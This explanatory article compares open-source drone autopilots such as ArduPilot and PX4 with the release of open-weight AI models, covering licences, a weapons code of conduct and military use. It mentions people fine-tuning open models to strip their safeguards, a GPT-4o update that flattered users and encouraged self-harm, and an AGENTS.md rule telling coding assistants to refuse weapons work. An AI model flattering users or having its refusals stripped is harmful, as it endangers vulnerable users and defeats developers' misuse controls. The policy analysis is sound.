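# Open-source drone autopilots and the release of open-weight AI models

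## Open autopilots, open-weight models and the decision to release

An open-source autopilot is a program that keeps a small unmanned aircraft stable and can fly it along a planned route without a pilot's constant input. Its developers publish the code, and anyone may use, change and share it for free. Hobbyists wrote one of the best known, ArduPilot, in the late 2000s to fly model planes and helicopters. Companies, universities and racing pilots adopted such programs, and armies and armed groups later did too. In June 2025 Ukrainian forces used ArduPilot to attack Russian air bases.

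AI developers face a choice that looks similar. A company that has trained a large model can keep it on its own computers and sell access, or it can publish the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its output) for anyone to download. Much of the debate about publishing weights concerns harms that have not happened yet. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, warned in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after developers had built or released the models in question. Flight software has a longer record. ArduPilot's code has been public since 2009, long enough for people to misuse it and for others to try to stop them.

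### The parts of a small drone

"Drone" can mean any vehicle without a person on board, including boats and submarines. Most of the aircraft discussed here are multicopters, which use several propellers for lift and can hover. Fixed-wing drones fly further and longer but are harder to fly and land, according to PX4's *Basic Concepts*, a beginner's guide from one of the main software projects. The parts described below are taken from that guide and from ArduPilot's *What You Need to Build a MultiCopter*.

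| Part | What it does | How a builder gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Frame, motors, propellers | Hold the aircraft together and lift it | Buys (some people make the frame) |
| Speed controllers | Give each motor the right amount of power | Buys |
| Battery | Powers everything, usually lithium polymer | Buys |
| Flight controller | Small circuit board with motion sensors, on which the autopilot runs | Buys |
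| GPS module | Gives the position that automatic flight needs | Buys |
| Radio transmitter and receiver | Carry the pilot's stick movements to the aircraft | Buys |
| Telemetry radio | Sends data both ways between aircraft and ground station | Buys |
| Firmware | The autopilot software on the flight controller | Downloads free |
| Ground station | Program on a laptop, tablet or phone for setting up the drone and planning routes | Downloads free |

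A first-person-view (FPV) drone also has a camera and a video transmitter, so the pilot can steer using video from the aircraft. Nearly all drones have a failsafe, an action they take automatically when they lose contact with the pilot. In PX4, the owner can choose whether the drone lands, holds its position or flies home.

Only the firmware and the ground station software are free. ArduPilot makes no hardware and leaves that to manufacturers. The division matters to anyone who wants to limit misuse, because somebody can stop a motor at the factory, at the seller and perhaps at a border, whereas a copy of the firmware takes seconds to make and does not use up the original. The line between hardware and software is a little blurred, because speed controllers and radio receivers run small programs of their own, some of which are also open source.

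### Free flight software and its licences

Three families of free flight software come up repeatedly: ArduPilot, PX4 and Betaflight. ArduPilot grew out of an online hobby community called DIY Drones and now runs planes, helicopters, ground vehicles, boats and submarines. Its developers say its purpose is "the peaceful benefit of all". PX4 covers much the same range, is popular with researchers and companies, and is managed by a non-profit, the Dronecode Foundation. Both date from 2009. Betaflight is mainly for people who steer by hand, in races and acrobatics, and its developers think anyone flying an FPV quadcopter is probably using it. The Linux Foundation's *Drone & Flight Controller Firmware* counts 9,901 contributors to PX4 and 6,455 to Betaflight.

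Software is open source when its developers publish the code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute it. Anyone can therefore create a fork, a separately maintained version that starts from a copy of the code. Betaflight came from a series of forks. MultiWii, a program that used a motion sensor from Nintendo's Wii game controllers, led to Baseflight. A disagreement among Baseflight's developers led to Cleanflight, and in 2015 people who wanted to experiment faster copied Cleanflight and called their version Betaflight. Nobody needed permission to make these forks, which also means that the original developers cannot stop a fork whose purpose they dislike.

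ROS Aerial's *Software* lists ArduPilot and Betaflight under version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3) and PX4 under a BSD licence. GPLv3 is a copyleft licence, which means that anyone who distributes a changed version must share its source code on the same terms. A company that sells a drone with modified ArduPilot therefore has to tell its customers that the software is open source and give them the code or a link to it. ArduPilot's *License (GPLv3)* explains that without this duty people keep even small improvements to themselves, and the project soon splits into incompatible versions. GPLv3 also requires that buyers of a consumer product be able to replace its firmware if the manufacturer stops supporting it. BSD is a permissive licence, so a company can improve PX4 and sell the result without sharing its changes. Neither type of licence limits what the aircraft may carry or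 whom it may serve.

That leaves both kinds of software open to dual use, meaning uses both civilian and military, or both harmless and harmful. PX4's beginner's guide mentions military applications in the same sentence as aerial photography, racing and surveying. The autopilot processes a route for mapping a field the same way as a route for an attack, because it handles positions and speeds and has no information about the purpose of the flight.

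### Open-weight models, safeguards and fine-tuning

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 as examples. People often call such models open source, usually wrongly, because most developers publish the weights but keep the training data and training code private. Some, including Meta, also add licence restrictions that open-source software would not normally have. A programmer can work out why an aircraft turned left by reading ArduPilot's code, but can learn almost nothing comparable about an AI model by reading its weights, which are a very large collection of numbers.

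People can change an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further. A developer might fine-tune a model on clinical records so that it writes better medical notes, or on texts in a language it handles badly. According to Bengio and colleagues, training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning needs far less money, skill and computing power, which is a large part of why researchers and small companies want the weights.

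Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, the measures that a maker builds into a product or model to prevent harmful use. On a drone, the standard example is geofencing, software that stops the aircraft from flying in listed areas, such as around airports. PX4 has a geofence too, but the operator sets the boundary. AI companies filter what goes into and comes out of a model, and they train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. A person with a private copy of the weights can leave out the filters. Removing the refusals takes some work, but a few steps of fine-tuning are often enough, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

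The term "dual-use" has a narrower official meaning in AI. NTIA used the definition in a 2023 presidential order, which describes a dual-use foundation model as a large, general model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts obtain chemical or biological weapons. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against those uses, which seems right because fine-tuning easily removes such safeguards.

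### What an AI developer decides

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access to a model, from one that no outsider can use, through chatbots and paid programming interfaces, to one whose weights, data and code are all free to download and use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary for misuse at the point on that scale where the weights become public.

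On 1 December 2026, Amazon (2026) announced Ergo, an open-weight model for software engineering and office tasks. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can use Ergo through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service, or download the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and run it on their own machines. If someone asks a hosted model for help with malicious software, the company can screen the request, investigate the customer and close the account. Anthropic does this for its closed models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A downloaded copy sends nothing back, so the company doesn't learn of the request and has no account to close.

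Mistakes in open-weight models are also harder to repair. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published later that year, which was downloaded more than three million times a month according to Casper and colleagues. A developer can ask Hugging Face to take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who already has the files can keep and share them. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central copy to delete.

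Hosted models are still not safe, because users get round their safeguards with carefully worded prompts and thieves could steal the weights. But the developer of a hosted model can notice misuse and respond to it. The developer gives up that ability with an open release, so its most useful work has to come earlier. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or fine-tune its own model for harmful purposes, as an attacker would, and measure the result. It can also stage the release, giving small groups access first and watching what they do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would allow full release only if the risk stays acceptable for both the original model and the uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions that others may make from it. Under the framework, a developer must re-evaluate a model that crosses a red line before publishing it.

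Publishing a model's weights has substantial benefits. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model without sending its data to anyone else. Academics can examine a powerful model without asking the company that built it. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 made such independent safety research possible. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for openness is that it prevents a few companies from holding all the power. Developers of open and closed models also share some views. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes its models, describes safe open-weight models as public goods. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic keeps its models closed, uses the same phrase in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) for models without dangerous capabilities, and opposes a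 ban. The two companies differ over which models are dangerous and how much proof a developer needs before publishing.

There is now little time for such decisions. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading ones were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. An American company that withholds a model may therefore delay public access to that model's abilities by only months.

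Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do without it. If a model explains how to pick a lock and any search engine turns up the same explanation, publishing the model adds almost no risk. NTIA compares a release with closed models, with other technologies and with the open models already in circulation. It adds that the existence of one unsafe model does not justify publishing another, and Bengio and colleagues point out that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

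### What the drone cases can test

The same reasoning applies to a weapon that runs free software. An armed group's use of ArduPilot or Betaflight proves that the software was useful to the group, but not that publishing the code made the attack possible. Openness may have caused the misuse, sped it up, or made little difference.

Openness caused the misuse if the group had no other way to fly, because no shop sold a suitable drone and nobody in the group could have written an autopilot. It sped up the misuse if a substitute existed but would have cost more or taken longer to adapt. Openness made little difference if the group could have switched to a shop-bought drone within a week, or if what it actually lacked was explosives, motors or trained pilots. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which software was on the aircraft, what else was for sale at the time and who adapted the software.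 Evidence from wars is rarely that complete, and the best-informed people often have reasons to keep quiet or exaggerate.

Attempts at prevention need the same scrutiny. Developers' rules against weapons work, manufacturers' built-in locks and governments' export restrictions may each have stopped somebody from getting a capability, or may only have changed which product they used. An AI developer should also recognise from the start that a model needs only a computer to run on, whereas flight code does no damage until somebody puts it on an aircraft, which needs parts that cost money. The largest models require specialised hardware, but Hedlin notes that some are small enough for a personal device.

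## ArduPilot: what the software does and its developers' rule against weapons

In May 2007 Chris Anderson, then editor of the technology magazine Wired, was building an unmanned plane around a Lego robotics kit. He started a website, DIY Drones, for people with the same hobby. Jordi Muñoz, whom he met through the site, built a model helicopter that could fly itself, and in 2009 it won the electronics retailer SparkFun's first contest for autonomous vehicles. That year the two men founded a company, 3D Robotics, and in May they released the first ArduPilot board, according to ArduPilot's own timeline. The board found the horizon with thermopiles, heat sensors that detect the difference between the warm ground and the colder sky. The "Ardu" in the name came from Arduino, a cheap programmable circuit board popular with hobbyists.

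Within two years, ArduPilot had much of what people now expect from an autopilot. Over the winter of 2009–10, Jason Short rewrote the program so that a plane could circle a point, fly home and react to a lost radio signal. Michael Oborne released a ground station, Mission Planner, in August 2010, and in April 2011 Short's multicopter flew a whole mission by itself. Other contributors added support for helicopters, rovers, submarines and boats, and for sailing boats in 2019. The software was also useful for civilian work. In 2014 a team from Canberra won the Outback Challenge, an Australian search-and-rescue contest, with an ArduPilot plane that delivered a bottle to a "lost" hiker, and searchers in Florida used another ArduPilot plane to help find a missing light aircraft.

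3D Robotics funded ArduPilot's developers until it cut jobs in March 2016. They formed a non-profit organisation that month, and in September they left the Dronecode Foundation after what ArduPilot called a "coup" by its largest corporate members. So they had no parent company to overrule them when they wrote a rule about weapons.

### What a builder gets for free

Pierre Kancir (2026), a contributor since 2014, presented a range of vehicles that run the same code in *ArduPilot*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM. They include an aircraft with 32 motors, a sailing rover and a delivery drone from the company Manna. ArduPilot mostly saves the builders of such vehicles tedious work. They would otherwise have to write a driver for every sensor, a way for the aircraft to communicate with a laptop, a flight recorder and a route-planning program, and then find the mistakes in all of it.

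ArduPilot's most valuable service may be helping developers find mistakes. They can crash a simulated aircraft repeatedly without damaging a real one. Close to a thousand automated tests run simulated vehicles through set tasks to check that a change to one part of the code has not broken another. A separate layer of code handles the differences between circuit boards, so a manufacturer with a new board does not need to rewrite the flight code. People with a supported board can install ready-made firmware.

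With ArduPilot, a small team can start with software that other people have already tested through many flights and crashes, instead of spending years developing its own.

### From sensor readings to motor commands

If a quadcopter's four motors ran at fixed speeds, a slight gust would tip it over, so the autopilot has to keep correcting the aircraft's tilt. On Pixhawk, a common family of flight controllers, ArduPilot does this 400 times a second.

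The autopilot bases each correction on sensor readings. Gyroscopes measure how fast the aircraft is turning, and accelerometers measure changes in its speed. A barometer gives height from air pressure, a compass gives heading, and GPS gives position. All of these sensors are imperfect. For example, small gyroscope errors add up over time, GPS readings arrive slowly and jump about, and electric currents in the aircraft can disturb the compass.

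ArduPilot therefore combines the readings in an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating something that no single sensor measures well. The filter uses the gyroscopes and accelerometers to predict the aircraft's current position and tilt. It then compares the prediction with the other sensors' readings and moves the estimate part of the way towards them, further for a sensor that has been reliable than for a noisy one. If GPS suddenly puts the aircraft 50 metres to the east but the accelerometers have registered no such movement, the filter can give the GPS reading little weight or ignore it. According to ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter (EKF)*, the main advantage over simpler methods is that a fault in one sensor has less effect.

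Once the autopilot has estimated the aircraft's position, it can steer the aircraft toward a target. A quadcopter has to lean to move sideways, and it has to rotate to lean, so the software uses nested feedback loops. The position loop converts the distance from the target into a desired speed and then a desired lean angle. The angle loop converts the difference between the desired and actual angles into a desired turning rate, and the rate loop converts the difference between the desired and actual turning rates into a command for the motors.

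Two moments in an example manoeuvre, in which an aircraft should lean 10° to the right, show why one loop would not be enough. The example's structure and command scale come from ArduPilot's *Copter Attitude Control*, but the two multipliers, called gains, are invented round numbers because every aircraft needs its own.

| | Early in the roll | Just before the target |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted roll angle | 10° | 10° |
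| Actual roll angle | 4° | 9° |
| Angle error | 6° | 1° |
| Target turning rate (error × 5) | 30° per second | 5° per second |
| Measured turning rate | 12° per second | 15° per second |
| Rate error | 18° per second | −10° per second |
| Motor command (rate error × 25) | +450 | −250 |

Commands range from −4500 (roll left as hard as possible) to +4500 (roll right as hard as possible). Early on, the aircraft is rolling too slowly, so the autopilot pushes it right with a tenth of the maximum command. One degree before the 10° target, the aircraft is rolling faster than it should, so the command has already changed sign and the motors are slowing the roll. A single loop that used only the angle would have kept pushing right until 10° and then overshot.

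The real rate loop adds two terms to this multiplication. One grows while an error persists, which corrects for problems such as an off-centre battery, and the other responds to how quickly the error is changing. The three terms together make the loop a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, a type also used in heating systems and factory machines. In the angle loop, ArduPilot replaces the fixed multiplier with a curve that flattens for large errors, so that the loop does not request a turning rate the aircraft cannot reach.

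The software then divides the command among the motors. If each motor of a hovering quadcopter runs at 50% power, a command of +450 might raise the two on the left to 55% and lower the two on the right to 45%. The total lift stays about the same and the aircraft rolls right. Sometimes requests conflict, and the software has to prioritize one. For example, an aircraft at full throttle cannot also roll hard, because rolling requires some motors to slow down. The cycle repeats every 2.5 milliseconds, during which an aircraft turning at 12° per second moves by 0.03°.

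The same arrangement works for other machines. ArduPilot's *General ArduCopter Attitude Controller Description* sets out the angle and rate loops for a traditional helicopter, where the command goes to the swashplate, the mechanism that tilts the rotor blades. Bitcraze, which makes a palm-sized research drone called the Crazyflie, describes almost the same chain in its own open firmware, from position to lean angle to turning rate to thrust. A competent engineer could therefore have learned how to stabilise a quadcopter without ArduPilot's open code, from a textbook or another project. The years of testing on so many kinds of vehicle would have been harder to replace.

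### Missions and failsafes

To plan a mission, the operator clicks a series of points on a map. DESOSA 2020's *Uplink to ArduPilot* (2020), an analysis of the software's structure, shows a circular flight plotted as points in Mission Planner. The ground station sends the list to the aircraft through MAVLink, an open protocol for messages between the two, and the autopilot stores it. In flight, the autopilot sets the next point on the list as its target position, and the control loops steer the aircraft toward it. When the aircraft is close enough, the autopilot moves on to the following point. An entry in the list can also be an action, such as taking off, waiting or releasing a load.

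Once the list is on board, the aircraft can fly it without a radio link, which is one reason failsafes matter. ArduPilot can react to a lost control signal, a low battery, the loss of GPS or the aircraft crossing a boundary set by its operator. A surveyor wants these failsafes so that a radio fault does not cause the drone to crash into a building. The developers knew that all of these features would be just as useful to someone planning an attack.

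### The Code of Conduct of 2018

The ArduPilot developers state their position on weapons in a Developer Code of Conduct dated 2 January 2018 (ArduPilot, 2018). Most of the document comes from the Contributor Covenant, a template that many open-source projects use against harassment and personal attacks. The developers added rules about weapons and about aircraft that carry people. The software is not certified for aircraft that carry people, and team members must not knowingly help with them.

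The developers' central pledge is to "not knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems using ArduPilot". If they have reason to suspect that a vehicle may become a weapon, they must also try to find out what their work is for. The code of conduct lists as unacceptable both changing ArduPilot to support weaponisation and knowingly designing, testing or using weaponised systems that run it.

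Most of the code of conduct covers only what people do within the project or in its name, so those parts don't apply to a contributor who is rude to strangers in private life. But the weapons rule applies whether or not the person is representing ArduPilot. It also has no exception for self-defence. Under a literal reading, a Ukrainian contributor who flies an armed ArduPilot drone against an invading army breaks the rule, just as a paid arms designer does.

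The rule is narrower in other respects. It covers only what developers do "knowingly", so one who fixes a navigation fault doesn't break it if an army later benefits. That limit is probably unavoidable, since almost every fix benefits all users. The code also doesn't define weaponisation or forbid work for armed forces. In 2015 researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 ArduPilot planes at once, and the school has kept its own copy of the ArduPilot repository. ArduPilot lists Insitu, a Boeing subsidiary best known for military surveillance drones, among the organisations that use the software for testing and development. The rule forbids a drone that drops a grenade but seems to allow one that carries a camera for soldiers. It is unclear whether it allows one that finds targets for artillery.

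### Whom the rule binds

Anyone who joins the development team accepts the code. A company that wants to be an official partner must pay at least $1,500, agree to the code and demonstrate compliance, for instance with a link to its website. In return, it gets the most valuable help that ArduPilot can withhold: a private support channel, access to part-time support engineers and a place in a monthly call with the core developers.

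| Who | Does the weapons rule apply? | What the project can do |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the development team | Yes, outside the project too | Reject the work, ban the person |
| Other contributor | Yes, outside the project too | Reject the work, ban the person |
| Company that wants to be a partner | Yes, and it must show compliance | Refuse the partnership |
| Person who asks for help | Has made no pledge | Decline to answer, remove the post |
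| Anyone who downloads the code | No | Nothing |

The developers can't use a code of conduct to take away rights that the licence gives everybody. *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (Hamill, 2025) quotes Amanda Brock, head of the open-source industry body OpenUK, as saying after the attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 that Ukraine could use ArduPilot again and that it "could equally be used by Russia". In Brock's view, the open-source community makes no judgement about users and leaves that to lawmakers. ArduPilot's developers evidently disagree in part. They do make a judgement, but they can apply it only to themselves and to people who want something from them.

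The existing sanctions have limited force. Maintainers can delete or reject code, comments and documentation, and can ban a contributor temporarily or permanently. A maintainer who ignores the code of conduct may face consequences from the rest of the leadership. These penalties suit a volunteer who values their reputation in the project, but they don't affect an engineer at an arms company who works on a private copy and never posts on the forum.

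### How developers talk about military use

In *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a thread on the ArduPilot forum, a user who kept seeing pictures of military drones with ArduPilot-related products asked whether the developers knew. One developer replied that the team had voted some years earlier to keep the project and its core developers out of weapons, but acknowledged that people were using ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts. The developer wrote that the team could do little "other than not supporting them and not advertise them".

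The person who replied also noted that ArduPilot supports search-and-rescue equipment, which can differ little from a weapon. No wording of the rule would remove that difficulty. Another participant admitted to having "always cringed a bit" at the functions for dropping flour bags or fruit, a popular game at model-aircraft meetings. A load dropped from a moving plane keeps its forward speed as it falls, so it has to be released before the plane is over the target. The software times the release in the same way for a bag of flour, a bottle of water for a hiker and a bomb. As a result, the participant had become choosy about whom to help.

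Others in the thread did not share the regret. One described armed drones running ArduPilot as a way to defend civilians against terrorists, and wrote that people have a right to freedom. Someone else then asked whether the thread could be closed, because it was turning into a list of ways to use the software as a weapon.

Some questions about military use are refused. In *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?*, a user asked how the software coped with electronic warfare, such as jamming, and whether anyone was testing it in Ukraine. The first reply warned that the subject was divisive and that weaponisation was against the code of conduct, but still made a general remark about shielding electronics from interference. The user answered that the Russians would hardly struggle with the moral dilemma. Someone then wrote on behalf of the project that it took no part in any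 war and would not discuss military matters.

The refusal was firmer on the forum of Blue Robotics, which makes parts for underwater vehicles. In *Right firmware for torpedo*, mertemin asked about a frame and firmware for an autonomous torpedo with a rear propeller and fins. The reply was that Blue Robotics did not support weapon designs and that ArduPilot's code disallowed such help too, so the rule was applied outside ArduPilot's own community. Oceanographers routinely use torpedo-shaped vehicles, and the request would probably have got a friendly answer if it had described the same shape as a "survey vehicle".

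### An instruction to AI coding assistants

The project has since extended the rule to non-human contributors. ArduPilot's developers now do part of their work with AI. On a developers' call in August, one of them asked for more access to Claude, Anthropic's model, and was told that the project had spare places on ChatGPT instead (ArduPilot, 2026). On the page for a code change from June 2026, whose branch had "claude" in its name, the contributor had ticked ArduPilot's box for "Checked by a human programmer".

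ArduPilot keeps its instructions for such tools in a file called AGENTS.md in its code repository, a copy of which is on the programming site CoCalc. Many AI coding tools look for a file with that name and read it before they start work. ArduPilot tells assistants to follow the Code of Conduct and "never generate code that supports weaponization". The human who submits the code is fully responsible for it and must disclose that an AI helped. The developers seem to expect some people to break the disclosure rule, because they tell any assistant that is asked to hide its part in the work to add a cake emoji to the description as a secret sign to the reviewer.

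Unlike the Code of Conduct, the file can have an effect on private computers that maintainers don't see. Everyone who copies the repository gets the file along with the code, so an assistant may read the weapons rule there and could refuse to help. But the user can then easily delete the file or switch to a tool that doesn't read it. The instruction is likely to work best against thoughtless misuse, for example by a student who has not considered what a project is for, and worst against an organised weapons programme.

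### How much difference the rule made

The rule did not keep ArduPilot out of wars. The people who used it to attack the Russian bases did not need the developers' permission. In June 2025, after the attack, Short wrote that he had just wanted "to make flying robots", and 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* quotes Anderson's reaction to the footage: "launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy".

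The rule has probably had a small practical effect by denying help to weapons projects. An armed group or weapons maker that is honest about its purpose cannot become an ArduPilot partner, ask the support engineers why its aircraft drifts, or get a feature for its weapon into the official version. It has to keep that feature in its own fork and adapt it whenever the main code changes. This is a nuisance for a state with an engineering staff. A few amateurs would miss the help more, but they can read the public documentation, search old forum answers and describe their project as a delivery drone. The rule therefore hinders honest people most, which is the serious point in the forum user's remark about the Russians.

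The influence on other groups' rules is easier to document. The ArduPilot Methodic Configurator, a related tool for setting up vehicles, repeats the weapons clauses almost word for word in its own code of conduct. Blue Robotics cited the original when it turned down the torpedo. Holybro, which makes flight controllers, goes further in its *Code of Conduct* and says it won't sell them for weapons or for military drones of any kind. It may have arrived at that policy independently. It is also in a stronger position than ArduPilot, because it can refuse to ship a flight controller.

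Rules like this can be fragile. The American drone maker Skydio long had a published principle against weaponising its aircraft. DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Adam Bry, now calls weaponisation "not our place to decide". The US Army had already tried grenade droppers on Skydio drones, and people inside the company who wanted to stop it had failed. Bry argues that companies that set such limits end up on the wrong side of moral questions. ArduPilot's rule has lasted since 2018, and the instruction to AI assistants suggests that the developers still mean it. But it has cost them less to keep, since turning away an arms company typically means giving up a partner fee of a few thousand dollars.

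The rule also came late. By January 2018, anyone could already download an autopilot with automatic missions, failsafes and the Kalman filter, under a licence that the developers could not withdraw. If they had stopped publishing then, they would have withheld only later improvements.

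## PX4, Auterion and CubePilot: two licences and the same military use

ArduPilot's weapons rule binds only people who join the project or want something from it. A licence applies more widely, because it comes with every copy of the code, including copies on weapons. ArduPilot and PX4 have opposite kinds of licence, and for almost two years they belonged to the same organisation. Their disagreement was about money and control, but it is a good test of how much a licence can affect military use.

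### The split of 2016

The Linux Foundation launched Dronecode in October 2014 to bring open-source drone projects under one non-profit structure. According to Dronecode, the founding members included 3D Robotics, the chipmakers Intel and Qualcomm, and the drone maker Yuneec. Kerner (2016), in *Linux Foundation Moves Dronecode Project Forward*, reported that Dronecode had 51 members by January 2016 and that they could choose between ArduPilot and PX4.

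Chris Anderson of 3D Robotics was Dronecode's chairman. In slides for a developers' meeting, Anderson (2015) had set out an "open core" model, in which companies would share the flight code and other "plumbing" and sell "high-value proprietary features" on top. He also ranked licences on a scale from "more viral" to "more monetizeable" and put GPLv3 at the viral end.

On 28 August 2016 Philip Rowse and Tom Pittenger, two directors who represented Dronecode's smaller members, told those members that PX4 would replace ArduPilot as the main flight code. Anderson confirmed it in a letter three days later. *Dronecodeに何が起こったのか?* (2016), an account of the dispute on the Japanese trade site drone.jp, gives Dronecode's two reasons: ArduPilot's unclear version control burdened companies that used the code, and GPLv3 no longer suited drones as they gained new functions.

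According to drone.jp, companies had kept their most valuable software closed by running it on a second computer attached to the flight controller. One example was a 3D Robotics feature that made the camera follow a person. By 2016 Qualcomm and others were designing flight controllers that could run this software too, and a company that built its own software into ArduPilot would have to disclose the source code. GPLv3 also gives everyone who receives the program a free licence to the patents needed to use it. Qualcomm earns a lot of money from patents, so the site suspects that it pushed hardest for the change.

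ArduPilot's developers called the change a coup. They said the highest-paying members removed all the main open-source projects from the organisation's structure and left only their own nominees on the technical committee. Those members then required every project to hand over its trademarks, accounts and web domains. PX4's leaders agreed, but ArduPilot's refused. One ArduPilot developer complained that five votes had been enough to make the change, even though most of the 50-odd members used ArduPilot.

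The two accounts largely agree that the big companies wanted to build closed products on the shared flight code and that GPLv3 prevented this. People on the ArduPilot forum argued about whether that was a reasonable thing to want. One participant worried about the right to install changed firmware, saying that if an owner altered a 50-pound crop sprayer and it crashed into a school, the parents would sue the manufacturer. A developer who posts as tridge answered that carmakers don't weld the wheels on to stop owners from fitting bad ones. In tridge's view, companies really wanted to control who sold add-ons and to push customers into buying new models.

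Neither side gave weapons as a reason for the split. ArduPilot adopted its Code of Conduct more than a year later.

### What an arms company owes under each licence

Suppose a company improves an open autopilot, installs it on a drone with a warhead and sells a thousand of them to a defence ministry. If it started from PX4, which has a BSD licence, it can keep its improvements secret. According to DroneAnalyst's *The Rise of Open-Source Drones*, the company must include the original copyright notice and licence text, and can't use the developers' names to endorse its product without permission.

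If the company started from ArduPilot, it must offer the ministry the source code of the modified autopilot under GPLv3. It owes the code only to whoever receives the program, although people, including Kerner, often describe this as a duty to give changes back to the project. The ministry is allowed to publish the code but has little reason to, and the project's developers might never hear of the sale.

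| Situation | ArduPilot (GPLv3) | PX4 (BSD) |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells armed drones with a modified autopilot | Must offer the buyer the autopilot's source code | Must include the copyright notice and licence text |
| The company adds a separate targeting program | Can usually keep that program closed | Can keep it closed |
| An army modifies the autopilot for its own drones | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
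| The original developers object to the war | Cannot withdraw permission | Cannot withdraw permission |

The army has no obligations under GPLv3 because section 2 lets people run and change the program without conditions as long as they don't pass it on. The same section lets the army hire a contractor to make changes exclusively for it. The right to reinstall firmware, which caused so much argument in 2016, would rarely matter because section 6 limits it mainly to consumer products, and a purpose-built strike drone isn't one.

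GPLv3 may even suit a military customer, since a ministry with the source code can repair its drones without the manufacturer and look for hidden weaknesses. The main drawback for the arms company is that it cannot keep the customer dependent on it for changes to the autopilot.

A company could also break the licence terms. Only the copyright holders can sue over a breach, and they have to discover it first, which is hard even for civilian products. DroneAnalyst estimated that brands using open-source technology accounted for 26% of commercial drones sold. A reader responded that companies prefer to hide their use of ArduPilot and PX4 "despite the licenses", and offered to identify the French ones. David Benowitz, who wrote the analysis, conceded that the estimate was a minimum.

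To prove that someone is selling a secret military fork, ArduPilot's developers would need to obtain a drone, extract its firmware and match it to their code. Strike drones usually destroy themselves, and their buyers do not want to help. Even with proof, a copyright claim would have little effect on an arms factory in a country already under sanctions.

### Why the developers cannot add a ban

A developer who objects to military use could add a clause forbidding it, but the licence would then no longer be open source. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the definition that most of the software industry uses and explains it in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)*. Under point 5, a licence must not discriminate against any person or group, and under point 6, it must not restrict anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor". A licence may remind users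 that export laws exist, but it may not include those laws' restrictions in its own terms.

In 2005 someone asked on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list for a licence that would keep software away from armies. Prabhakar (2005), in *restricting the use of open source software*, answered that any such licence would contradict point 6 of the Open Source Definition. The limits on use in some AI model licences also conflict with point 6.

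GPLv3 itself is an obstacle to banning weapons use. Section 10 forbids people who pass the program on to impose "any further restrictions" on the rights it grants, and section 7 lets recipients remove any that have been added. On a plain reading, an arms company that found "no weapons" added to ArduPilot's licence could delete the words and keep using the software. PX4's BSD licence has no equivalent clause, so a company could sell its own version of PX4 under a contract that forbids weapons, but the buyer could still download the original without that condition.

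At least one project has modified the GPL to exclude military use. Gasperson (2006), in *New 'No Military Use' GPL For GPU*, reported that the developers of GPU, a program for sharing computing power between PCs, had released it under such a licence. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, objected that the licence text is itself under copyright. Free Software Magazine's *Can the Terms of the GPL Prevent GNU/Linux being used for War?* explains that developers may reuse the terms in another licence if they rename it and drop the preamble. ArduPilot could in principle adopt a renamed licence that excludes military use, but it would need the consent of hundreds of contributors or would have to rewrite their code, and the versions already published would stay under GPLv3.

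Richard Stallman, who wrote the original GPL, would not want a ban on military use in any case. In the GNU Project's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, he condemns wars of aggression but not "fighting back", and recalls trying to persuade armies to adopt free software because they could check it for back doors. He also argues that conditions on use would achieve little of what their supporters want.

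That argument is probably right about armies at war. A ban would have applied to both Ukraine and Russia, and would have hurt whichever side took copyright more seriously. The argument is less convincing about companies that sell openly in countries with working courts. An American or German arms company could not easily ignore a no-weapons clause in PX4's licence. It would have had to spend time and money buying or writing another autopilot.

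### From PX4 to Auterion's strike drones

Lorenz Meier created PX4 at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, then co-founded Auterion in 2017 to build a business on it. According to Resilience Media, the company began with delivery and mapping drones and turned to defence after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The publication quotes Meier as saying "We see ourselves as a war tech company".

Auterion's main product, AuterionOS, contains a commercial version of PX4. For small drones, it runs on Skynode S, which the Dronecode Foundation's *2025 Annual Report* describes as a 38-gram board that combines a flight controller with a second computer and a chip for AI. Before 2016, companies had kept flight control and other onboard computing on separate computers.

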